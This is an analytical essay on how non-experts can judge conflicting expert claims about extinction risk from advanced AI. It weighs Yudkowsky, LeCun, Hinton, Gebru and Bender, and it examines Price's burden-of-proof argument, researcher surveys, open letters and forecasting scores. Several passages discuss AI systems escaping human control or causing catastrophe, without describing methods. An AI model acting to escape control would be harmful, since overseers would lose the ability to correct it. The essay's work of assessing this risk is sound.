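A rule requiring a degree would exclude Yudkowsky, yet Collier calls him "inarguably the founder" of AI safety. In 2000 he set up what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, originally to build a superintelligence, but he soon became more concerned with preventing a disaster. He wants to stop the work of the leading AI companies, but Ball notes that he helped introduce the founders of one, DeepMind, to their first funder, and that Altman has credited him with a critical part in the decision to start another, OpenAI.

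*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The book reached the *New York Times* best-seller list, and its reviewers had to decide how to treat a highly influential author who has no formal qualifications.

Neither Ball nor Collier mentions Yudkowsky's lack of a degree. Ball gives Yudkowsky's influence as the reason to listen to him, but rejects the book's argument. He thinks the book explains current models well but skips the essential steps: how developers would get from these models to a far more advanced one, why safeguards would inevitably fail, and why everyone would necessarily die. He complains about expertise only when the authors turn to geopolitics. He says they often admit to stepping outside their field, then confidently recommend that nuclear powers threaten military strikes on any country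 that pursues the research.

Collier shares the worry about superintelligent AI and examines the argument most closely. The book argues that humanity gets only one attempt at making a superintelligence safe. She points out that this depends on a fast takeoff, a sharp jump from below human ability to far above it. If progress is more continuous, people will have several chances to learn from their mistakes. Yet the book gives fast takeoff two sentences in its introduction and never defends it. In response to an earlier version of her review, Yudkowsky said his case doesn't need a fast takeoff. She replies that without one, his certainty is very hard to justify.

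Other reviewers differed on whether to discuss Yudkowsky himself or the book's claim. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* treats the truth of the claim as the only thing that matters. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, also focuses on the argument, looking for gaps in its reasoning. Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, attributes Yudkowsky's fears to an obsession with death and a modern dread of a machine god. Even if that diagnosis is right, the claim could still be true. In *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus placed the truth somewhere between the views of the physicist Max Tegmark, who had called the book the most important of the decade, and the *New York Times*, which had compared it to Scientology.

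Yudkowsky's reputation brought him readers. One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum wrote in *review of if anyone builds it everyone dies* of expecting a clear account from the founder of the field and finding a vague and abstract one. In Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, three founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, say that their critics in AI safety share no standard argument or text but do have Yudkowsky as a central figure. They chose to answer his version of the case because of that standing, though he may not be its best advocate.

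### Gebru and Bender before Hinton

Gebru and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, don't fit on either side of the deference argument. They have academic credentials, and Gebru helped lead a research team at Google, but they reject both the industry's promises and the fear of extinction. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which they wrote with others, warns that large language models produce plausible text without grasping its meaning, absorb prejudice from their training data, use a great deal of energy and mislead people who mistake fluent text for understanding. On this account, the danger comes from what companies do with the systems, which can cause harm without having goals of their own.

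Google managers objected to the paper before it appeared and wanted Gebru to withdraw it or remove Google employees' names. She left in December 2020. She says Google fired her, while the company said it had accepted her resignation. The press covered the story largely as a conflict between a company and an employee, and thousands of people signed a letter supporting her.

Hinton left Google on good terms in May 2023, and his departure led television news to cover the risk of human extinction. When CNN asked him about colleagues who had spoken up earlier, he said their concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who runs the messaging service Signal, criticised him for not supporting Gebru when it would have helped her.

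Several things could explain the different receptions. Hinton was far more eminent, and the harm he described was far larger. ChatGPT had also made AI familiar to the public in the meantime. Supporters of Gebru and Bender add that people took women, and a Black woman in particular, less seriously than an elderly male laureate. Two cases aren't enough to separate these explanations. But the difference is hard to attribute to a lack of relevant expertise, since the 2021 paper was about language models and one of its authors is a linguist.

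The March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models also used the two women's credentials for a cause they opposed, citing *Stochastic Parrots* in its first footnote. The paper's authors replied that they agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as labelling synthetic media, but called its talk of powerful digital minds fearmongering and hype.

The underlying dispute is factual. Hinton says that language models understand what they are saying, at least to a degree, while Bender says that a system trained only on text has no access to what the words refer to. Because Hinton knows more about how networks learn and Bender knows more about meaning, readers told to defer to the experts still have to decide which kind of knowledge matters more.

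### Anderson's criteria, applied to LeCun and Yudkowsky

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson wanted tests that anyone with a high-school education and a web browser could use. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she proposed that lay people ask whether a speaker is in a position to know, is honest, and answers to evidence and criticism. The tests gave a clear result when she applied them to climate change, but they are harder to apply to LeCun and Yudkowsky.

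Anderson ranks expertise on eight levels. Laypersons are at the bottom, followed by people with science degrees, scientists from other fields, scientists from other fields who have useful collateral skills, and people trained in the field itself. The top three levels are active researchers, researchers whose findings other experts build on, and leaders who have won major prizes or opened up important lines of research. If the field is machine learning, LeCun is at the top and Yudkowsky at the bottom. If it is AI safety, LeCun drops to a scientist with collateral skills, and Yudkowsky becomes impossible to place, because he has no degree, like a layperson, but opened up the line of research, like a leader. Anderson designed the scale for established sciences, where people who open up lines of research usually have degrees too.

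The honesty test covers conflicts of interest, scientific fraud, misleading use of evidence and misrepresentation of opponents. Fraud hardly arises, because neither LeCun nor Yudkowsky bases his view of extinction on his own experiments. Both have a stake, since LeCun has an AI company and Yudkowsky's institute depends on donors who fear AI. Both have also been uncharitable. LeCun says many people in AI safety have an agenda, and Yudkowsky and Soares compare researchers who are optimistic about controlling AI to alchemists who promised to turn lead into gold. These are reasons to check what each man says about his opponents, but they don't favour one over the other.

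The third test is whether speakers hold themselves accountable to other experts. Anderson counts it against them if they avoid peer review or take a claim to the press before making the case to colleagues. LeCun's technical work is peer reviewed, but he has made his case against extinction risk mainly in interviews and on social media. Yudkowsky has made his case mainly on blogs and in a book for the general public. Anderson also counts voluntary association with crackpots against speakers. Ball mentions some disreputable people inspired by Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, but Yudkowsky didn't choose his readers, so they shouldn't count against him.

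Speakers also fail if they keep repeating a claim after someone has publicly refuted it, without answering the refutation. Anderson imagines an evolution denier who says that there are no transitional fossils. When a palaeontologist lists a series of whale ancestors, the denier just repeats his claim. He would pass if he replied, falsely, that two of those ancestors were reptiles, because a lay observer can check only whether a reply has the form of a rational response. LeCun and Yudkowsky both pass this test. LeCun answered Russell point by point, and Yudkowsky responded to Collier and has admitted that he was wrong to dismiss neural networks.

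A speaker can pass that test and still be unmoved by evidence. In 2006, Collier writes, Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would write an AI by hand, and he argued that its values would change drastically as it improved itself. Now he stresses that developers grow AIs through training, and argues that this will give them alien values. His conclusion has stayed the same even though he has reversed the premise. If he replies that superintelligence is dangerous however anyone builds it, it is unclear why the book spends so long on how today's models work. LeCun deserves the same scrutiny. If he counts every failure like this year's as only bad engineering, it is hard to see which one would change his mind.

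So the tests don't show which of the two men to trust, and Anderson doesn't claim that they always will. She expects disagreement at the edge of a science and advises laypersons to suspend judgement until the great majority of trustworthy experts, with varied backgrounds and methods, agree. That is good advice about what to believe, but a legislator who suspends judgement about AGI risk still has to vote on a bill.

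### Who has to prove what

The philosopher Huw Price, who used to direct research at a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, thinks the two sides of the dispute don't have equal burdens. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) starts from the risk-management rule that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. In a simple version, a precaution that costs C and would prevent a catastrophe with loss L is worth taking if the probability of the catastrophe is greater than C/L. That threshold falls as L grows.

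Price borrows two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms treat many people with chest pain who turn out to be fine, because missing a heart attack is much worse. Criminal courts let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse. In each case, the burden of proof depends on which error is worse. Wrongly dismissing a risk of extinction would be far worse than wrongly investigating one, so Price concludes that those who want to set the risk aside need much stronger evidence than those who raise it. He holds experts to the same standard, and says those who dismiss the risk should also estimate the chance that they are wrong.

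Safety standards in other fields offer a rough guide to how sure someone should be before dismissing the danger from AGI. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, although engineers put the actual figure near 1 in 100. After the *Challenger* exploded in 1986, it emerged that managers had overruled the engineers who warned against launching in the cold. Price estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and suggests this as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. Taken at face value, that limit means someone who dismisses the danger must be more than 99.99999% sure. The comparison is shaky, since people take flights repeatedly and nobody has said what the equivalent of one flight would be for AGI.

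His main target was the 2023 *Nature* editorial on talk of doomsday. He objected that the editors called the concerns of scientists such as Russell fearmongering and questioned their motives, and he argued that the journal could not have had the expertise to be so certain. He answered the fear that talk of extinction crowds out present harms by saying that regulators need to deal with both. Gebru might reply that attention is limited in practice, even if regulators should deal with both.

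The usual objection to arguments like this is Pascal's mugging, a term Yudkowsky coined. A stranger demands your wallet and threatens to use secret powers to kill a trillion people if you refuse. He is almost certainly lying, but if a big enough loss makes any probability matter, he can always name a number of victims that makes it rational to pay. By the same reasoning, whoever predicts the worst disaster from a technology wins the argument about it.

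Price accepts that this is a reasonable worry and gives two replies. Decision-makers have to rely on the expertise of the people who raise an alarm, and the probabilities that researchers give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Both replies depend on knowing whom to believe, and LeCun puts the probability at effectively zero. But a reader can take the risk seriously without settling that dispute. Suppose she is 90% confident that LeCun is right and 10% confident in an expert who puts the risk at 10%. Her own estimate should then be about 1%, which is 100,000 times the aviation figure. To get below that figure, she would have to be almost certain that every alarmed expert is wrong. Hinton's and Russell's credentials give her a reason to take them more seriously than the mugger, though they don't prove that either man is right.

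*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, instead puts the burden of proof on Yudkowsky and Soares, saying that their extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. This standard is compatible with Price's because the two apply to different claims. The claim that superintelligence will certainly kill everyone does need extraordinary evidence, but Price defends only the claim that the chance is too large to ignore, which needs much less.

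His asymmetry is also weaker when the precaution is itself dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares would ban anyone from owning more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and would back their controls with military force. Ball thinks this could start a nuclear war, and Collier reports that mainstream safety organisations expect such limits to wreck the world economy. A rule that takes unlikely disasters seriously must also count a small chance of nuclear war. The low bar strongly supports research, monitoring and emergency planning, which cost little if the alarm proves false, but it can't justify a threat of air strikes without comparing the risks of the threat with those it is meant to prevent.

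## What expert surveys and joint statements show about agreement

A reader who can't choose between Hinton, Bengio, Russell and LeCun may want to know what thousands of their colleagues think. Several teams have surveyed AI researchers, campaigners have collected signatures, and governments have commissioned a joint scientific report. How useful these are as evidence about AGI risk depends on who took part and how independently they reached their views.

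### When agreement is evidence

AI researchers fall between Goldman's two cases, the expert who only echoes another and the expert who reaches the same view independently. They do their own work, but they read the same papers and learned from many of the same teachers, so they probably share some mistakes.

Statisticians can put a number on what shared mistakes cost. Suppose n researchers estimate the same quantity, each with an error of variance σ², and any two of their errors have correlation ρ. (If ρ is 0 the errors are unrelated, and if it is 1 everyone errs identically.) The error of their average then has variance

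σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

Adding researchers shrinks the second term but does not change the first. If ρ is only 0.1, the average of 1,000 researchers is about as accurate as the average of ten independent ones, and the average of a million would be hardly more accurate. Nobody knows what ρ is for opinions about extinction. A large survey can therefore measure researchers' opinions very precisely and still be a poor guide to whether those opinions are right.

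A survey can also misrepresent expert opinion if its organisers invite the wrong group, or if an unusual part of the right group answers. Nick Bostrom and Vincent Müller surveyed the 100 most cited AI researchers in 2012 and 2013. In their invitation, reprinted in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Bostrom and Müller, 2025), they told recipients that the results would reflect researchers' actual views only if nearly everybody answered. None of the large surveys since then has come close to that response rate.

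### Four surveys

AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, runs the best-known survey series. In October 2023 it wrote to everyone it could reach who had recently published at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of the 2,778 people who took part. The paper describes them as experts in AI research, not in forecasting, who may also lack expertise in the non-technical forces that shape AI's future. AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio summarised them in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

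A team at University College London (UCL) distrusted this approach and tried another in the summer of 2024 (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). They wrote to researchers with AI papers on a popular preprint site, including social scientists who study AI and scientists who apply it in other fields. They asked about benefits, harms and regulation, and let respondents state their main worry in their own words.

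In late 2025 a third team ran a Delphi study, which is an anonymous survey in several rounds. Between rounds, panel members see the spread of answers and the reasons people gave, and may revise their own answers. The aim is to let experts learn from one another without deferring to whoever is most senior or most insistent. The study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), included 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds.

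| Survey | Who received invitations | Response | Question | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | About 20,000 authors from six leading AI venues | 15% (2,778 people) | Probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median of 5% or 10%, depending on the version |
| Successor survey, December 2024, as Portfolio reports it | 19,874 authors from the same six venues | 10% (2,052 people, of whom the team analysed 1,580) | The same | Median of 10% and mean of 18.3% on the general version |
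| O’Donovan and colleagues, June and July 2024 | 99,516 authors of AI preprints | 7.6% started and the team analysed 4.3% (4,260 people) | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3% named existential risk |
| Saeri and colleagues, September to November 2025 | Specialists in AI risk, some of them self-nominated | 20% of the 826 invitees whom the team could track (272 people in all) | Probability of five levels of harm over five years, for each of 24 risks | Average of at least 10% for catastrophe on 18 of the 24 |

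The Delphi figure describes a much smaller disaster than the other figures do, although it looks the most alarming. Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage. So a panellist who gave AI-enabled cyberattacks a 20% chance of catastrophe may have meant something far short of extinction. The 18 risks also overlap, and the team warns against adding up their probabilities.

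To qualify for the panel, people needed at least two years in a relevant role, such as work at an AI lab or on AI governance, or at least three substantial contributions on AI governance and risk. They rated only the risks they said they knew about, so some ratings come from as few as 34 people. About 40% of the panel came through a public self-nomination form or professional networks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who put themselves forward for a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do.

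The Delphi method also deliberately gives up some independence. Panellists who move towards one another after round one may have corrected a misunderstanding, or may have drifted towards the middle because they could see where it was. They didn't converge much on how bad the harms would be. Saeri and colleagues say that experts differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe, and they report averages without claiming a consensus. If half a panel says 0% and the other half says 20%, the average is 10%, which no panellist gave as an estimate. The panel agreed far more about who should act, and gave the main responsibility for addressing most risks to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI.

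### A forced probability and an open question

The UCL survey and AI Impacts' latest survey went to similar populations within six months of each other. In AI Impacts' survey, 51% of respondents gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing extinction or something comparable. In UCL's, 3% said existential risk worried them most. A newspaper could report from the first figure that half of AI researchers fear for humanity, or from the second that almost none do.

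Both figures could be accurate, even about the same people. Few homeowners would name fire as their biggest worry about their house, yet most insure against it. In 2023 Grace and colleagues also asked AI Impacts' respondents how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information, such as deepfakes, came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A powerful AI system that causes a catastrophe because its goals are wrong came seventh when the team ranked the scenarios by how many people chose "extreme". So people who give extinction a median probability of 5% or 10% also rank deepfakes above it as a concern, much as UCL's respondents did.

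Researchers can also be optimistic about AI and still see a risk of great harm. In the UCL survey, 87% thought that AI's benefits equal or outweigh its risks. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% thought that machines better than people at every task were more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

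Each method distorts opinion in its own way. An open question with room for one worry records only the first that comes to mind. The results also depend on how coders categorize the answers. Karanam and her colleagues sorted 3,718 answers by hand for *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, and she says that subjective judgement shaped the categories. They separated "existential risk" (3.4%) from "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). Some answers received more than one label, but if these five categories did not overlap, they would total 12%, more than any single category in the survey. The team did combine four kinds of use and misuse into a cluster of nearly 25%. Loss of control is a minority worry on any count, but reporting 12% instead of 3.4% would have made it look much more common.

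Requiring a probability has the opposite fault, because even people with no number in mind must give one. O'Donovan and colleagues complain that this treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future and hides how uncertain they are. Grace and colleagues did publish the spread of answers, which is very wide, but people usually quote the median. That median is fragile because respondents tend to choose round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so it can jump from one to the other when only a few people change their minds.

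Between the last two surveys, the median answer to the general question about extinction doubled, from 5% to 10%. But across all three versions of the question, the share of people who answered 10% or more rose only from about 47% to 51%. If the two samples are comparable, opinion became somewhat more pessimistic, but the typical researcher probably did not become twice as worried.

The wording of a question also changes the answers in ways that are hard to defend. One version in 2023 asked about extinction or disempowerment from any AI advances, and 47% of those who saw it gave a probability of at least 10%. Another asked only about cases where people fail to control advanced AI, and 51% gave at least 10%. The second event is part of the first, so it can't be more probable. That gap is small enough to be chance, but others are not. The 2023 respondents put a 50% chance on machines outperforming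 people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance on machines being able to take over every occupation only by 2116. Grace and colleagues admit that they don't know why the answers to two such similar questions were about 70 years apart, and count this against the accuracy of the forecasts. They also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when participants first saw the odds of some rare events.

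*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports on a 2019 survey of researchers who had published at two of the same conferences. Their median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2%, according to Grace and colleagues. In 2022, another team asked computational linguists whether it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 36% agreed. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers how plausible it was that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. About 64% called it very or somewhat plausible, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. That poll is too small to be strong evidence, and "plausible" could mean a probability anywhere from 1% to 90%.

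Many researchers in the field put more than a token probability on extinction, so these results rule out the claim that researchers regard it as a fantasy. They also rule out the claim that most researchers are preoccupied with it. But the surveys can't support a precise figure, and someone who quotes "5%" or "10%" as the field's estimate is reporting an answer to one question in one format.

### Objections to AI Impacts' survey

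In early 2024, newspapers reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The figure came from a survey led by Katja Grace. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* included objections from several people in the field and Grace's replies.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined an invitation to take the survey after reading the questions. He said that many of them were written from the point of view of people who expect doom. In particular, respondents to some questions had to assume that machines better than people at every task will eventually exist, which not every researcher accepts. The question on long-run impact did begin with that assumption, but the three versions of the extinction question did not, and their medians were as high or higher. Removing the assumption would therefore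 probably not have removed the result.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He objected that the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction, and said such vague ideas draw attention away from more urgent problems. Grace replied that it is worth running at least one survey to find out whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a longer defence from 2025, she adds that half of the respondents answered a question about everyday risks such as misinformation before any question mentioned extinction.

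Dietterich also doubted that people filling in a questionnaire carry out a careful risk analysis, and nobody asked them to back up their numbers. Grace largely concedes this, calling the answers rough estimates that should often prompt closer study rather than action on the exact figures. She defends collecting them because people used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and because policymakers have to act on somebody's guess. The first reason is good. The second depends on whether AI researchers guess better than other people about a question that is only partly about AI, which the survey can't show.

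Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, objected that AI Impacts had expanded its list from two venues to six but still left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She had ignored her own invitation, as she does most emails from strangers asking her to do more work, and she suspected that busy senior people would answer less often than junior ones. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) confirms this, reporting that researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as invitees in general. But Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the probability people gave to extremely bad outcomes. Her complaint about the ethics conferences is harder to answer, because nobody who publishes only there received the questions.

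The remaining objection was about funding. AI Impacts has received grants from organisations linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that ranks causes by how much good it expects them to do and treats AI as a major threat to humanity. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies the movement, said that more and more people were having second thoughts about letting it set the agenda for AI. Grace replied that she could hardly disprove the association, but that she had written one of the best accounts of the arguments against expecting AI to cause human extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than outsiders suppose. She later added that funding for such work is easy to find, so the team has little reason to please anyone. She also said that much of the money goes to paying respondents to reduce bias.

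A team's shared outlook is more likely to influence which questions it asks than to make it tamper with the answers, and nothing in the exchange suggests tampering. AI Impacts asked about extinction in four ways because its staff consider extinction important. UCL's team let people name any worry because they suspected that talk of extinction had crowded out other concerns. Each team got a result that suits its outlook, which is a good reason to read the two surveys together.

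### People who don't answer

Even a well-worded survey question gives misleading results if the people who answer it differ in their views from those who don't. This is called non-response bias. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 researchers, 250 are alarmed about AI and 750 are not. If 20% of the alarmed researchers answer a survey and 10% of the others do, the organisers receive 50 alarmed answers and 75 others. They report that 40% of respondents are alarmed, although the share among all 1,000 researchers is 25%.

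In general, if a share s of respondents is alarmed and alarmed people are r times as likely to answer, the true share is

s / [s + r(1 − s)].

With s = 0.4 and r = 2, this gives 0.4/1.6, or 25%. A larger sample doesn't help, since 100,000 researchers who behaved the same way would produce the same 40%.

The formula also shows how large the bias would have to be to overturn a result. In AI Impacts' latest survey, 51% of respondents gave extinction or something similar at least a 10% chance. If researchers with that view were twice as likely to respond as the others, the true share would be about 34%. For the true share to be 10%, they would have to be more than nine times as likely to respond. Since only a tenth of invitees responded, about half of the researchers with that view would have had to reply, compared with about one in twenty of the others. This is possible, but concern about AI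 risk would have to have a very strong effect on who replied, even though the invitation revealed little about the survey's topic.

A reader commenting under Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, objected that researchers unconcerned about AI risk may never have opened the survey. AI Impacts gives several reasons to think this effect was small in 2023. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but 95% of those who answered one reached the end, so few quit on reaching the extinction questions. AI Impacts also found that women were about two-thirds as likely to take part as invitees in general and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of the population. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also answered less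 often, and they gave higher probabilities of extinction, which would make the published figure too low.

Comparing respondents with non-respondents can reveal only differences that the organisers can look up. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that in the 2019 survey, 91% of respondents and 89% of non-respondents were men. The two groups were similar in gender balance, but this does not show whether they feared AI equally.

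Grace's team asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. Those who said "a little" or "very little" had no obvious motive to take part, yet they gave a median probability of extinction or disempowerment of 5%, the same as for all respondents. This is Grace's best evidence that the 5% median isn't due to worried people being more eager to take part.

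That check has a drawback, though, because the people least likely to bias the survey also have the least to contribute. If people who can barely remember thinking about a subject give the same median as everyone else, their answers may reflect how people fill in questionnaires more than anything about AI. Five per cent is a natural answer when a disaster seems unlikely but ruling it out would feel foolish. Grace and colleagues found that people who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. As in Field's survey, the link doesn't show whether the thinking or the worry came first.

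The UCL survey is more exposed to non-response bias. O'Donovan and colleagues offered no payment and assume some self-selection, but they report no comparison between people who answered and people who didn't. Grace also points out that O'Donovan's team excluded about a fifth of the completed surveys, which the team says was because those respondents hadn't ticked a consent box. Nobody knows whether the missing 96% would have named existential risk more or less often.

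All of these lists also miss some of the people who know the newest systems best. According to Portfolio, the AI Impacts team thinks its latest survey underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues the survey draws names from. The answers were more than 18 months old when they were published, and they predate the containment failures that Bengio and LeCun argued about in 2026.

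### Signatures without a denominator

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the pause letter, which covered systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it. That May, another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published the one-sentence statement on extinction, which Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed.

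Signatures on an open letter can't be turned into a percentage of agreement, because nobody knows how many people read the letter. A survey team, by contrast, knows how many people it invited. Thirty thousand signatories could be most of the people who read a letter carefully or a tiny fraction of them. People who didn't sign may disagree, dislike one phrase, or never have seen the text. Opponents usually have no way to sign against a statement, so their disagreement goes unrecorded unless they write their own letter.

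Signatures are also less independent than survey answers, because organisers approach people they know and others are more likely to sign when they see a famous name at the top of the list. Signatories can therefore share the same errors, so the thousandth signature adds almost no evidence about the risk beyond the first few dozen.

People can sign the same short statement and still disagree about what it leaves out. The extinction statement gives no probability or date, and proposes no policy beyond making the problem a global priority. A researcher who puts the risk at 1% and one who puts it at 50% could both sign it, and both would be consistent by Price's reasoning about large losses. The pause letter proposed a specific step but gave several reasons for it, including propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control over civilisation, so its signatories may have supported the pause for different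 reasons.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a joint statement from July 2026, has the same limits. Its list of signatories shows who endorses the text, but not what share of AI researchers would.

Unlike an anonymous survey, a signed statement still lets readers look up each signatory's work, employer and earlier opinions, and apply the tests that Goldman and Anderson proposed. Readers can also check some claims without knowing what share of researchers agree. For example, the claim that no serious AI researcher fears extinction is false if even a few serious researchers sign a statement saying they do, however many colleagues declined.

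Recorded interviews work in much the same way. In 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research released conversations with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade acknowledges that the group isn't representative. It recruited through its own contacts, mainly people with something to say agreed to take part, and members of safety teams were overrepresented. The interviews are good evidence that some insiders are very worried, and they let viewers hear why, but they don't show how common the worry is.

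### The International AI Safety Report

After a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review chaired by Bengio, to find out what experts agree on. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Saeri and colleagues note that the report covers threats ranging from algorithmic bias to a catastrophic loss of control.

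About 100 specialists contribute to each edition. The European Union, the United Nations, the OECD and about 30 governments nominate members of a panel that advises the writers. The chair and the writers have the final say over the content, and they don't recommend policies.

This procedure brings in countries that conference surveys reach poorly, and gives no single company or foundation control over who takes part. But the participants aren't a representative sample of researchers, because officials nominate people they know and trust. Bengio, the chair who leads the writing, has also publicly taken a side in the dispute over extinction. Scores of other people read and criticise the drafts, so his position doesn't make the text unreliable, but a sceptic could reasonably ask how the emphasis would differ if LeCun were chair.

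Where experts disagree, the report describes the range of opinion without taking a vote. The 2025 edition reported broad agreement that existing systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control, but said opinion varied greatly on whether later systems would escape it. Some experts thought this implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but considered it severe enough to deserve attention.

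A survey average would have hidden that split. But the report doesn't include the number of experts who held each view, so "some" could mean three people or forty. A legislator can cite it to show that some informed people consider loss of control likely and others consider it implausible, but not to claim that either group is the majority.

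## Forecasting records as evidence of credibility

Surveys and official reports can show a legislator what experts believe about AGI risk, but not whose judgement is good. The experts' past predictions might show that. Goldman's test of track records doesn't depend on credentials or on agreement among experts, so Yudkowsky could earn a good record without a degree, and LeCun could have a bad one despite his Turing Award. To apply the test, someone has to write questions with dates and clear answers, collect a probability from each person, and wait for the outcomes.

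### How forecasters keep score

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as she says they will. It should rain on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain. Calibration alone doesn't make her forecasts useful. If it rains on 30% of days in her city, she could give a 30% chance every morning and be perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts wouldn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

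The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, also penalises forecasts that fail to tell wet days from dry ones. For a yes-or-no question it is

(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster's overall score is her average across questions, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who is certain and wrong scores 1. If the true probability of an event is q, the expected score works out as q(1 − q) + (p − q)². She can't change the first term, and the second is smallest when p equals q, so she does best by reporting what she really thinks.

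A superforecaster is someone who scored near the top of a large forecasting tournament. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues used the name for the best 2% or so of volunteers in contests that an American intelligence agency funded from 2011. Most of the questions were about world politics and had answers within a year or two. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the average question in a later comparison of superforecasters with other people stayed open for 214 days. It also cites work by Tetlock on 25-year forecasts, in which experts beat simple extrapolation on some kinds of question but did much worse than they had over two years. A forecast about extinction by 2100 covers about three times as long as those 25-year forecasts.

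### Scoring a forecast of extinction

Suppose one forecaster gives a 3% chance that AI wipes out humanity by 2100 and another gives 0.4%. If humanity survives, their Brier scores (squared errors, so lower is better) would be 0.0009 and 0.000016, a difference of less than a thousandth of a point. The scores for forecasts of 60% and 70% on an ordinary event that then happens differ by 0.07, about 80 times as much. If AI did wipe out humanity, the two forecasters would score 0.94 and 0.99, but nobody would be alive to calculate the scores.

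Goldman's method of comparing likelihoods gives the same result. If a novice trusts both forecasters equally and lives to see 2101, her confidence in the pessimist should fall from 50% to about 49.3%. After three quarters of a century, she would have learned almost nothing about which forecaster had judged the risk better.

Many forecasts of rare disasters would show whether people who give a 3% chance or people who give a 0.4% chance are more accurate. If 100 unrelated disasters each have a 3% chance, the probability that at least one happens is about 95%. If each has a 0.4% chance, it is about 33%. Researchers could therefore test people on rare events that leave survivors, such as dam failures, though skill at forecasting dam failures may not carry over to AI.

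*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance rather than chance. If a die has a star on one face and might have one on each of three others, someone asked how confident she is of rolling a star could reasonably answer 1/6, while someone asked how plausible a star is might say 4/6. CSET favours methods that keep the two answers apart. A Brier score needs a single number, so a forecaster who knows very little still has to pick one. A gap between 0.4% and 3% may therefore partly reflect how each person handles ignorance.

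### What old predictions of AI showed

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to 1950. More than a third of the predictors put it 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and like earlier predictions that had already failed.

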